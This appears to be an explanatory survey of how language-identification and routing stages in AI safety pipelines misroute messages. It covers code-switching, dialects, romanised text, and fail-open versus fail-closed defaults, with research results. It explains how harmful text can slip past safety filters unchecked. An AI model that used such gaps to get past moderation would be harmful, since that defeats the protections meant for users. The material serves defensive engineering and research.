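# Language detection and routing errors in AI safety pipelines

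## Which stages come before a safety filter, and how can they fail?

A safety pipeline is the series of stages a message passes through before an AI service or social media platform allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. The best-known stage is the safety filter, a model or rule set that judges whether a text is harmful; some papers call it a guard model or guardrail. In many services, other programs run first. One identifies the message's language, another labels its topic or risk, and a third uses those labels to choose which filter, policy, model or human reviewer handles it. A mistake in these earlier stages can cause even a good filter to run on text in the wrong language, apply the wrong rules or not run at all.

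Such a pipeline is a compound AI system, a service that combines several models and programs that pass work to one another. The term comes from "The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems", a 2024 post by Zaharia and colleagues on Berkeley's AI research blog. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the post's definition, which covers any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. Another survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), credits the same post but includes only systems built around a large language model (the kind of model behind a chatbot). The wider definition is more useful here because routing errors also arise in moderation pipelines made only of small classifiers, which the narrower definition excludes.

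Lee and colleagues represent a compound system as a graph. Each node *i* applies an operation to its input to produce an output, Y<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>; Θ<sub>i</sub>), where Θ<sub>i</sub> stands for the node's settings, such as model weights or prompts. A switch between nodes *i* and *j*, c<sub>ij</sub>(τ), equals 1 if data flows from *i* to *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Its value depends on τ, the state of the system so far, including what earlier nodes have produced. A router is a stage that sets these switches, so a wrong language label can flip a switch and cause a different operation to run on the message.

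### Two messages through a simple pipeline

Suppose a service for students runs a chatbot behind a five-stage pipeline. One student writes, "My exam is tomorrow and I can't sleep. Any tips?" Another writes, "Write a note telling my neighbour I'll hurt her if she calls the police again."

Both messages first go to a language detector, a program for language identification (LID), the task of naming the language or languages of a text. It labels both English. An input classifier, a model that labels a message by topic or risk before the main model answers, then marks the first as "health" and the second as "violence". The router looks up these labels in a table of rules. For English and health, the table lists the English safety filter with an ordinary threshold of 0.5. For English and violence, it lists the same filter with a threshold of 0.3, so that weaker signs of harm trigger a flag, and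 a reviewer who reads English. The filter gives the exam question a harm score of 0.03 and the threat a score of 0.91. In the last stage, the service compares each score with its threshold. It lets the chatbot answer the first student, and it blocks and escalates the second message.

Suppose the first student writes, "Mañana tengo el exam and I can't sleep, any tips?" This is code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. A detector that can output only one label must call the sentence Spanish or English, and either label leaves out part of it. Varieties, which are distinct forms of a language such as dialects and national standards, are also difficult to detect because their spelling can differ greatly from the standard. For example, "I have no time today" is "I ha hüt kei Ziit" in Swiss German and "Ich habe heute keine Zeit" in standard German, with all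 five words spelled differently. Some communities mix languages and also use local forms of them. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built for Singapore, where everyday writing mixes English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil with local slang and abbreviations.

If the second student's threat arrives in Swiss German and the detector labels it Dutch, the router sends it to the Dutch filter. The router has followed its table, but this is still a wrong route, meaning a routing decision that differs from the one the system's rules prescribe for the true language, topic or risk. Working systems have a similar structure. For example, *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a multilingual guard built from a detection and routing module, a translator and a safety evaluator.

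### Why builders add the early stages

Speed and computing requirements matter at every stage. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes an image-moderation system for child safety whose first stage takes 11.7 milliseconds per image. The slower second stage runs only when the first flags an image as potentially unsafe or ambiguous, or when the image contains text. This keeps the average delay low, but if the first stage wrongly clears an image without text, the second stage never checks it. Text filters can also be small. The classifier that Tan and colleagues trained has 0.85 million parameters, occupies 3.2 megabytes and runs on an ordinary processor, although it needs a much larger OpenAI model to turn text into numbers first. When filters are this small, a builder can use a separate one for each region, but the system then needs a way to choose among them.

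A second reason to detect language is that some filters cover only a few languages. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells its Bedrock Guardrails in two tiers. According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the Standard tier's content filters cover more than eighty languages and scripts, while the Classic tier's cover English, French and Spanish. Some builders still have reason to keep the Classic tier, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, because they need time to migrate or their users mostly write in those three languages. Microsoft trained and tested its Content Safety models in eight languages and warns that in others "the quality might vary". A service whose users write in languages its filter doesn't cover needs a detector to know when to translate a message, try another filter or refer the message to a person.

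Language identification has been used to route text from early on. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1974 description in which the person identifying the language was typically a clerk, filing documents in unfamiliar languages for other people to read. Today the recipient is often a program. Commercial detectors still reliably identify only a few hundred of the more than 7,000 spoken languages in written form.

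Finally, different topics call for different rules. A question about stab wounds is routine in a nursing course but worrying in a chat between two angry teenagers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that separate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and grade each on four severity levels, so a developer can be strict about one and lenient about another. Tan and colleagues went further, using harm categories drawn up for Singapore.

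### The kinds of failure

The Swiss German threat sent to the Dutch filter is an example of routing to the wrong filter. How much this error matters depends on how much filter performance varies across languages, and it can vary widely. Tan and colleagues scored OpenAI's moderation filter on Singaporean test texts by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only when a filter catches most harmful texts and most of what it flags is harmful. The filter scored 64.0 on Singlish, the local mixed English, and 7.4 on Tamil, so routing Tamil text to it provides almost no protection.

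Sometimes the builder has no suitable filter to route text to. AWS warns that "Guardrails are ineffective with languages that aren't supported." Language support can also differ between checks in the same product. In the AWS Standard tier, the check for denied topics (subjects that the builder has ruled out) covers Hindi written in Latin letters and Zulu, but AWS lists neither for the content filters, which check for things like hate and violence. A threat in Zulu can therefore be labeled and routed correctly but still reach a content filter that AWS does not list as supporting Zulu.

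A message can also reach the right filter under the wrong threshold or policy. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a builder can attach one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's, so a strict setting on the model does not apply if the agent has a looser one. Small technical faults can do similar damage. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incident reports from compound AI systems. In one incident, rounding slightly changed a confidence threshold of 0.85 as it passed between two programs. A strict equality check then failed and silently dropped 23% of the results.

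A fallback is the model or action that takes over when a classifier fires or a stage gives no usable answer. Services that have one can send a message to the wrong model. In such a chatbot, a false alarm on the exam question changes which model answers it. Services that escalate messages to human reviewers can also choose the wrong reviewer. A German reader can probably work out the Swiss German sentence above, but a reviewer who knows only Dutch may have to guess, and the guess then counts as a human decision.

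Lastly, a stage can time out. Timeouts that spread through a system made up 6.7% of the incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection. In eight of those ten cases, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80% within minutes. A slow language detector at the front of a pipeline could delay plain English messages as well as difficult ones.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a stage crashes or times out, the service needs a rule for the waiting message. It can fail open, which lets the message through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. Failing open raises the miss rate, the share of harmful texts allowed through, because messages such as a threat to a neighbour get past. Failing closed raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts flagged, because it also blocks harmless messages, such as one from a sleepless student the night before an exam.

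Vendors use different defaults. Microsoft documents one for its Azure OpenAI filter, while others appear in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* page, Fiddler's setup guide and Cisco's *Fail modes*, which covers its DefenseClaw tool.

| Documentation | What goes wrong | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The filter is down or too slow | Open: the request completes without filtering |
| LiteLLM | The guardrail is unreachable | Closed: the user's request returns an error |
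| Fiddler | The guardrail is unreachable | Closed |
| Fiddler | A check inside the guardrail fails or times out | Open |
| Cisco | The gateway is unreachable | Open |
| Cisco | The answer is malformed or lacks an action | Open |

Fiddler's two defaults are opposites, so a builder who has tested only what happens when the guardrail is unreachable could wrongly conclude that the product always fails closed. The reason to fail open is to keep the application available. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI models, offers a mode that blocks violations but lets messages through when the guardrail itself has an error, so that an outage at the guardrail's provider does not take down the whole application. It recommends the stricter mode, which blocks in both cases, for services that need strict compliance.

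Failing open can also be easy to overlook. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with status code 400. When the filter does not run on the model's answer, the request returns 200, the code for success, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry inside the results object. If a developer's program doesn't check for that entry, it will treat unfiltered text as filtered.

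### Why the errors stay hidden

Neither setting helps with a wrong label, because a wrong label raises no error. The detector returns a language, the router finds a matching rule, and the filter scores the text it receives. Dent and colleagues typed a harmless Louisiana Creole sentence meaning "I just made this example to show why it does not work" into Google Translate. The program labelled it Bambara, a West African language, and produced a translation that began sensibly and ended in "coffee li marsh pa". Anyone who reads that translation can tell that something went wrong. If the next stage had been a safety filter, it might have returned a harm score of 0.04, and a reader couldn't tell from that score whether the filter handles the language well or not at all.

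*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme form of this in a classifier built to rank medical messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. One copy of the model was missing its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units the model can process. It still loaded without an error and returned well-formed probabilities for text it could not process at all. Those probabilities were its class prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns when it has no information from the input. Nothing in the model's output looked unusual, and the fault was found only by a check against something outside the model. Medical triage differs from moderation, but many safety filters are text classifiers with the same parts.

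These faults also last longer. Of Paul and Nandy's 150 incidents, 51% were silent, meaning the system kept producing wrong outputs that passed every health check. Teams took 4.2 days on average to detect a silent failure and 12 minutes to detect a crash. The reports cover compound AI systems in general, not safety filters specifically, so the percentages may not carry over. They probably understate the problem, though, because the collection includes only incidents that someone had already found and traced to a documented cause.

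Testing each stage separately can miss failures of the whole pipeline. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on safety engineering to argue that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification. A detector can meet its accuracy target on standard languages, and a Dutch filter can pass all its tests in Dutch, while the Swiss German threat gets past both. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes such missed failures to evaluation habits that still treat safety failures as mostly local and visible in the output.

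*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a classifier for TikTok videos, warns that a single overall accuracy figure is compatible with errors that fall almost entirely on one language group. For example, if 2% of messages are in a variety that the detector mislabels, and the pipeline decides correctly on half of those and 98% of the rest, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 97.04%. That is less than one percentage point below the 98% the service would report without those messages, even though half of the decisions about them are wrong.

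## Why do language detectors fail on text that mixes languages?

The student's message, "Mañana tengo el exam and I can't sleep, any tips?", has three Spanish words and seven English ones. Most detectors return a single label for it, and those that can return several usually miss the second language too. The main causes are how detectors turn letters into scores and the text developers train them on.

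### From letters to a label

Many detectors are built on fastText, an open-source text classifier. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), these detectors are the de facto standard for processing very large text collections because they are efficient and work well across many languages. Other detectors use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for gathering training text from the web, rules them out at that scale as too slow and expensive.

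A fastText detector cuts each word into character n-grams, which are short runs of letters. "Tengo" contains "ten", "eng" and "ngo", and "eng" also occurs in the English word "length". Training gives every n-gram a vector (a list of numbers), and common words also get their own. The detector adds up each word's vectors, then averages these sums to get one vector, **x**, for the whole message. Averaging discards word order, so **x** doesn't record that the message starts in Spanish and then switches.

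The message vector **x** then goes through a linear layer, which has a vector of weights, **b**<sub>k</sub>, for each language *k*. The message's score for that language is the dot product z<sub>k</sub> = **b**<sub>k</sub> · **x**. Because this step is linear, the message's score for a language is the average of its words' scores. Suppose the seven English words average 8 for English and −1 for Spanish, while the three Spanish words average −2 for English and 9 for Spanish. The message then scores (7 × 8 − 3 × 2) / 10 = 5 for English and (3 × 9 − 7 × 1) / 10 = 2 for Spanish. Both scores are well above those of most other languages, so at this point they are still good evidence that the message contains both English and Spanish.

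### Why the languages compete

The last step is usually a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

The alternative is to pass each score separately through a sigmoid, s<sub>k</sub> = 1 / (1 + exp(−z<sub>k</sub>)), which gives a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other languages. With an invented score of −1 for Dutch, the student's message comes out like this:

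| Language | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.950 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 2 | 0.047 | 0.881 |
| Dutch | −1 | 0.002 | 0.269 |

The softmax turns a three-point gap between scores into a probability ratio of about twenty to one. If the English score rose to 6 and the Spanish score stayed at 2, the Spanish probability would drop from 0.047 to 0.018, although the evidence for Spanish hadn't changed. The sigmoid output for Spanish would stay at 0.881.

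A builder can let a softmax detector return several labels by accepting every language above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 it can return at most three, because four probabilities above 0.3 would add up to more than 1. It can also return none if a short message fits several languages almost equally well. If Spanish, Galician, Catalan and Portuguese score 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7, the highest probability is 0.29, so no language passes and the router needs a fallback.

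The two methods also differ in training. A softmax detector learns by minimising −log p for the one correct language, which pushes every other language down. Sigmoid scores usually go with binary cross-entropy, which treats each language as a separate yes-or-no question. If y<sub>k</sub> is 1 when language *k* is present and 0 when it isn't, the loss is

−Σ<sub>k</sub> [y<sub>k</sub> log s<sub>k</sub> + (1 − y<sub>k</sub>) log(1 − s<sub>k</sub>)]

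This formula allows two languages to both be correct. But if every training sentence has only one language, the detector is never trained on an example in which two are correct.

### An early test of both methods

In *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) compared three detectors fast enough to search the web for mixed text. The first, OpenLID, is a fastText model with a softmax, and the team accepted every label that scored above 0.3. The second, MultiLID, is the team's own model, which was trained on the same single-language data but uses sigmoids. A fixed threshold worked badly for MultiLID, so it returns the highest-scoring language, plus the second-highest if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean of all the scores. The third, Franc, compares a text's three-letter sequences with typical ones for each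 of 414 languages.

The strictest measure was exact match, the share of sentences for which the detector returns all the correct languages and no others. OpenLID scored 0.926 on FLORES, a collection of clean, professionally translated sentences in about 200 language varieties. It scored 0.417 on the Spanish-English set and 0.021 on the Turkish-English set.

These scores aren't directly comparable, because the six "mixed" test sets also contain sentences in one language, in very different proportions. The team therefore scored the mixed sentences separately as well:

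| Test set | Share of sentences that are mixed | OpenLID, all sentences | OpenLID, mixed only | MultiLID, mixed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-English | 98.9% | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.062 |
| Indonesian-English | 93.5% | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.153 |
| Basque-Spanish | 59.8% | 0.360 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Spanish-English | 35.2% | 0.417 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Chinese-English | 27.8% | 0.507 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
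| Standard-Egyptian Arabic | 14.5% | 0.625 | 0.037 | 0.099 |

The smaller a set's share of mixed sentences, the higher OpenLID's score on all its sentences, without exception. OpenLID never gets more than 4% of the mixed sentences fully right, so most of the apparent difference between Spanish-English and Turkish-English comes from the single-language sentences. MultiLID does better on mixed sentences in all six sets, so scoring each language independently helps, but its best result is only about 15%. It also does worse on clean text, with an exact match of 0.861 on FLORES.

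Burchell and colleagues reported two more lenient measures that give credit for partly correct answers or penalize spurious labels. One of them, Hamming loss, is the share of all yes-or-no label decisions that are wrong. OpenLID's loss on Turkish-English was only 0.00531, but this still amounts to about one wrong label per sentence because the detector makes 201 such decisions for each sentence. This would be expected if the detector found Turkish and missed English, and OpenLID did find Turkish in 95.2% of the sentences that contained it but English in only 3.2% of the sentences that contained English.

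The false positive rate is how often a detector assigns a language to sentences that don't contain it. OpenLID had the lowest rate on five of the six sets, partly because it often returned no label, as it did for 12% of the mixed Spanish-English sentences. That may be reasonable when collecting web text, since unlabeled sentences can be left out, but a safety pipeline has to do something with every message.

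Sometimes the label was a language that didn't appear in the text. OpenLID labelled the Turkish-English example "deri ceket sezonu acilsinnnnnn cool kids of bursaaaaa" as Latvian. Burchell and colleagues suspect that the repeated letters caused the error by creating n-grams that ordinary Turkish and English don't have.

### Clean text, tweets and unsupported languages

In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight detectors on five single-language collections, including FLORES and tweets, and averaged each detector's F1 scores across languages. ConLID, a detector designed to handle unfamiliar kinds of text, scored 94.1 on FLORES but 59.2 on tweets.

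Some older detectors appear to do the reverse. LangDetect's score rises from 21.4 on FLORES to 72.2 on the tweets. This happens because a detector gets zero for any language it has no label for, and FLORES has far more such languages than the tweets do. Ojo and colleagues therefore also scored each detector only on the languages it supports.

| Detector | FLORES, all languages | Tweets, all languages | FLORES, supported only | Tweets, supported only |
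|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 33.4 | 64.4 | 95.5 | 64.4 |
| LangDetect | 21.4 | 72.2 | 99.7 | 75.7 |
| Franc | 65.8 | 30.5 | 82.9 | 30.5 |
| LangID | 30.0 | 77.4 | 91.4 | 77.4 |
| FastText | 85.6 | 71.1 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| OpenLID | 86.8 | 67.2 | 92.7 | 67.2 |
| ConLID | 94.1 | 59.2 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GlotLID | 93.3 | 71.8 | 95.7 | 71.8 |

On supported languages, all eight detectors do 14 to 52 points worse on tweets. The tweets cover at most eight languages, so the choice of languages may explain some of the gap, but informal writing is a likely cause of much of it.

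Coverage also explains why LangDetect's average over all five collections rises from 41.9 to 91.3 when only supported languages count. In FLORES, it supports 44 of 201 languages and scores 99.7 on them. Counting the other 157 as zeros lowers the average to about 21.8, close to the 21.4 in the table. The average for supported languages is useful to a service that knows its users write only in those languages. If users write in other languages, the detector will mislabel many of their messages.

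For mixed text, Ojo and colleagues counted a full match when a detector's two highest-ranked languages were the two correct ones. The highest full-match rate for any language pair was OpenLID's 16.0% on Basque-Spanish. No detector exceeded 0.44% on Hindi-English or 0.38% on Chinese-English.

This test didn't require the second language to score above a threshold, so the threshold can't fully explain the failures. In most sentences, the second correct language wasn't among the top two guesses.

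### Hiding the first language to find the second

*MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) gives the example of a Turkish sentence about a film and a song that ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranks Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian, while English comes fifteenth. North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar and Turkmen are related to Turkish and share many n-grams with it, so each Turkish word also raises their scores.

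MaskLID is a method for detecting the second language in a mixed text when relatives of the first language rank above it. It doesn't require training a new detector. It runs an existing detector on the text and takes the top language, which is Turkish in the Turkish-English example. It then scores each word separately and hides the words for which Turkish ranks near the top. If enough text remains, it runs the detector again. With the Turkish words hidden, OpenLID gives English a probability of 0.9999.

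The method hides every word with Turkish among its top few languages, even if another language scores higher. Some Turkish words may score higher for Azerbaijani, and if those stayed in the text, the second round could return Azerbaijani. A minimum length, which Kargaran and colleagues set at 20 bytes, stops the process before the remaining text is too short to identify.

With GlotLID as the detector, MaskLID raised the number of Turkish-English sentences with exactly the right two labels from 4 to 91 out of 333. Nepali-English rose from 0 to 22 out of 712, and Hindi-English from 5 to 29 out of 253. With OpenLID, Basque-Spanish rose from 9 to 47 out of 440. These gains are large, but even in the best result, Turkish-English, almost three quarters of the sentences are still mislabeled.

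The method also reports a second language in some text that has only one. With it, GlotLID correctly labelled 459 of 508 English-only sentences, down from 486. Raising the minimum length to 25 bytes increased that number to 473 but cut the Turkish-English result from 91 to 67.

One weakness of MaskLID is that it relies on scores for single words from detectors trained on whole sentences. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a FLORES sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. When they trained a similar detector, LiteLID-v2, on both sentences and isolated words, the average for single words rose to 0.50, while the average for sentences stayed at 0.96.

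They also replaced the repeated masking with one calculation over the whole sentence. Let c<sub>l,t</sub> be the score of word *t* for language *l*, and let y<sub>l,t</sub> be 1 if the program assigns the word to that language and 0 otherwise. The program chooses the assignment that maximises

Σ<sub>l</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> c<sub>l,t</sub> y<sub>l,t</sub>

with at most one language per word and a limit on the number of languages per sentence. Stricter settings subtract a penalty for each language used and require a minimum amount of text in it, so a few odd-looking words don't add a language.

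Considering all the words at once helps because MaskLID can't undo an early mistake. In one French-Wolof sentence, MaskLID correctly identified Wolof first but also labelled the French words "vraiment" and "préssion" as Wolof, which left too little French for a second round. Across the test data, MaskLID assigned no language to 23% of words, compared with 3% for the new method's balanced setting.

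The retest covered eight language pairs and the ten languages in them. The last column below applies the results to a hypothetical stream of 1,000 messages, 50 of which mix languages.

| Method, using LiteLID-v2 | Exact match, mixed | Exact match, one language | Fully correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top label only | 0.00 | 0.99 | about 941 |
| MaskLID | 0.39 | 0.94 | about 913 |
| New method, cautious setting | 0.42 | 0.96 | about 933 |
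| New method, balanced setting | 0.54 | 0.88 | about 863 |
| New method, mixed-text setting | 0.67 | 0.04 | about 72 |

The setting that detects the most mixed text is almost useless on single-language text because it nearly always returns two languages, often labeling plain English as English and Dutch. The detector that gets every mixed message wrong has the highest overall accuracy, so a builder who compares detectors by that measure would choose it.

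Whether that would be the wrong choice depends on how the labels are used. If an extra label only means that a second filter also runs, it may be acceptable to wrongly label 114 single-language messages in order to find both languages in 27 of the 50 mixed ones. It may not be acceptable if an extra label sends the message to a human reviewer. The choice also depends on how much time is available, because the balanced setting took about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, ten to twenty times as long as MaskLID.

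### Labelling each word

A different approach is to train a model to label each word using the words around it. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer that covers 111 combinations of language and script and labels each token, meaning a word or part of a word. On a test corpus with eleven language pairs, it labelled 93.2% of tokens correctly on average, compared with 54.6% for CLD3 and 33.6% for MaskLID. MaskLID's score is probably low partly because it leaves some words unassigned.

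The change of model was only part of the improvement. Hong and colleagues first trained the transformer on 123.4 million single-language examples, and it got 53.8% of tokens right on the same corpus, slightly less than CLD3. Accuracy rose to 93.2% after they added about 634,000 mixed-language examples. Some of these were existing code-switched texts, and the team made the others by swapping English words and loanwords in ordinary text.

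The code-switched training texts came from the same corpus as the first test set, which probably inflates the result. On a second test set, which gives a fairer estimate, training on the mixed examples raised accuracy from 77.4% to 94.5% for German, Spanish and Chinese, each mixed with English. Turkish-German is the only language pair in either test that doesn't include English, so the results provide little evidence about pairs such as French and Wolof.

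A router would still need a rule for turning token labels into a decision. Hong and colleagues choose the language of a whole sentence by majority vote over its tokens. For the student's message, that vote would give English and omit Spanish again, even if every token were labelled correctly.

### When a borrowed word looks like mixing

With Kazakh and Russian, detectors often report a second language that isn't there, whereas in the earlier cases they mainly missed one. Both languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, and everyday Kazakh contains many Russian loanwords. In "Качествосы жақсы, арзан", a Kazakh comment that something is good quality and cheap, the first word is a Russian noun with a Kazakh ending. Savelyev (2026), in *Loanword or Switch?*, counts the comment as Kazakh and uses "mixed" only for messages that switch between Russian and Kazakh clauses.

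The number of messages that count as mixed depends heavily on the definition. A simple rule based on letters typical of each language flagged 27,628 Telegram messages as mixed, but when Savelyev checked them by hand, only 460 (about 1.7%) fit the definition. On a test set of 461 messages, the off-the-shelf detector Lingua found 98.8% of the mixed ones, but 23% of the messages it labeled as mixed were in one language.

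Savelyev concludes that the problem comes mostly from how annotators decide which messages count as mixed, and less from the model. The results only partly support this. With the same training labels, a model based on three-letter sequences found 70.8% of the mixed messages, while a transformer that reads the whole message found 95.0%. Savelyev was also the only annotator, so nobody knows how often a second Kazakh-Russian speaker would choose the same labels.

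Even so, the study gives some idea of how common mixing can be. The transformer labelled 4.9% of 331,468 comments and reviews as mixed, close to the one in twenty assumed in the calculation above. That share would be much higher if loanwords counted as mixing. Burchell and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in Spanish-English tweets, where linguists disagree about whether a single English word is a switch or a borrowing. For a safety pipeline, whether the Kazakh filter can handle Russian loanwords usually matters more than how linguists classify them.

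### Familiar languages in unfamiliar letters

Many people write their language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. This practice, called romanisation, often accompanies code-switching and removes one of a detector's best clues. Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a Perso-Arabic one, so a detector can separate them by their characters alone. In Latin letters, people write the word for "complete" as "sampoorn", "samporan" or "sampuran" in both languages.

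In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) used a program to convert Cyrillic text in languages including Russian, Bulgarian and Serbian into Latin letters. FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID had labelled the original text almost perfectly, but all three scored zero on the converted text. The converted text is more regular than what people type, but scores of zero leave little doubt that these detectors depend on the script.

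The gap is smaller, though still large, for detectors trained on romanised text. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark of Indian languages. The best earlier systems reached nearly 99% accuracy on its native-script text and just over 80% on its romanised text, where a simple fastText model reached 71.5%.

Developers had trained earlier detectors on text romanised by a program that spelled each word the same way every time, but people's spellings vary. Benton and colleagues instead generated up to eight likely spellings of each word and picked among them at random, favouring the likelier ones. A fastText model trained on the original text plus ten differently spelled copies reached 90.5%. Adding some real romanised text from the web raised this to 92.2%, slightly ahead of a much larger transformer trained on the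 same data. Varied spelling in the training data therefore mattered more than a bigger model. The test covered 20 South Asian languages, one at a time, so it didn't measure how well the method works on romanised text that also mixes languages.

In *IndicTriMix*, Mishra, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers to label each word in romanised sentences that mix English and Hindi with either Gujarati or Bengali. F1 for Hindi words was about 0.99 on test sentences put together by fixed rules, like the training data, but only 0.75 to 0.78 on more natural sentences that a language model wrote and two experts labelled. F1 for English words on the more natural sentences was at least 0.99. The team suggests that similar spellings across the languages and small numbers of Hindi words in some test sets both contributed to the lower Hindi scores.

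Adding native-script text to a detector's training data doesn't always help. *EnTaCs* (2026) describes a word-level detector for romanised Tamil mixed with English that got worse when its training data also included text in Tamil script. The model probably learned to treat the script as the only sign of Tamil and relied less on grammar and word forms.

Poor detection can also make later detectors worse. Developers often discard web text when a detector isn't confident about its language, and romanised text is among the first they discard. Benton and colleagues point out that developers may then train new detectors on collections that lack most romanised text.

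### Large language models as detectors

A chatbot service could ask a large language model which languages a message contains. *CS-YODAS* (2026), a dataset of code-switched speech, includes a prompt that instructs the model to identify every language in a transcript and check the text word by word. The prompt also instructs it not to "only write down the dominant language", which is the mistake softmax detectors make.

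It is less clear how well this works on mixed text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared GlotLID, a small specialised model, with four OpenAI models on text with one label per line. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5, a model from 2025, had an F1 of 91.8, against 93.5 for GlotLID. Over 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID 90.0. GlotLID had an advantage in the larger test because, for many rare languages, both its training data and the test data come largely from Bible translations, but it also scored higher in the smaller test and cost far less.

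*CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) tested language models on mixed text, though its main results concern answering questions. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 85.6% in English, 86.3% in mixed Spanish and English, and 70.8% in mixed Tamil and English. Mixing didn't always lower scores, and the second language made a big difference. GPT-4o was the newest model tested and is far behind those of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do.

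Cost may also matter less for a chatbot than for a web collection. *FineWeb2* covers a huge number of pages, and no large model would otherwise process most of them at that stage. A chatbot service already runs a large model on each message it answers, so adding a small transformer such as MixLID would probably cost little more. A platform that checks every public post without generating replies has a stronger reason to keep the faster detectors.

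## Why are dialects and rare languages given the wrong label?

Detectors also mislabel messages written in a single language, such as the Swiss German threat that went to the Dutch filter. These errors have three causes. Developers may have trained the detector without any text in the message's language or dialect. The sentence may be correct in several varieties, so that no single label is right. Or the language may be so rare that most messages given its label are in other languages, even if the detector seldom makes that mistake. More training text helps when a variety is missing, but it doesn't change how ambiguous a sentence is or how rare a language is.

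### English that detectors did not recognise

African-American English is a dialect of American English with its own grammar, pronunciation and, online, spelling. In the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", "den" means "then" and "finna" means "about to". The open-source detector langid.py labelled this tweet Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

To find out how common such errors were, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59.2 million tweets sent from known places in the United States in 2013 to census figures for each neighbourhood. They then trained a statistical model to learn which words were associated with which population groups. The resulting dataset had 830,000 tweets from users whose wording the model linked strongly to African-American neighbourhoods, and 7.3 million from users it linked to white ones. The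 groups are approximate because the model had no data on the race of individual authors.

Langid.py labelled 13.2% of the first set and 7.6% of the second as non-English. Twitter's detector had a smaller gap, 8.4% against 5.9%. The team read 300 of the tweets that the detectors had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Spelling is a likely reason for the errors, because "iont" (I don't) and "talmbout" (talking about) contain letter sequences that are uncommon in standard English.

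The language of short tweets is harder to identify, and the two groups write tweets of different lengths, which could have explained part of the gap. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) therefore compared tweets of similar length. They drew 2,500 tweets from each group in each of four length bands and ran four detectors on all 20,000. The table shows the percentage of tweets in the shortest and longest bands that each detector labelled English.

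| Detector | Up to 5 words, African-American | Up to 5 words, white | Over 15 words, African-American | Over 15 words, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

Tweet length accounts for some of the gap, but not all of it. The gap was widest in the shortest tweets for three of the detectors, but for langid.py it peaked at 7.0 points in tweets of six to ten words. Twitter's detector did slightly better on the African-American set when tweets were longer than 15 words. That would have helped few of the people affected, because 41.7% of the tweets in that set had five words or fewer.

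### Adding the missing text

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor used their neighbourhood model to correct langid.py's labels. They accepted every English label, and changed any other label to English if the model assigned at least 90% of the tweet's wording to the African-American, Hispanic and white groups together. On tweets from 2014, this raised the share recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5% for the African-American set and from 96.8% to 99.9% for the white set. Those percentages assume that every tweet in both sets was in English, which the earlier reading suggests is nearly true.

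That remedy depends on detailed census data, which many countries lack for their dialects. Retraining on tweets is a more general option. For *A Dataset and Classifier for Recognizing Social Media English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2017) labelled 10,502 tweets from around the world by hand and measured recall, the share of English tweets that a detector labels English. Retraining langid.py on other tweets with checked labels raised its recall from 88.6% to 94.0%.

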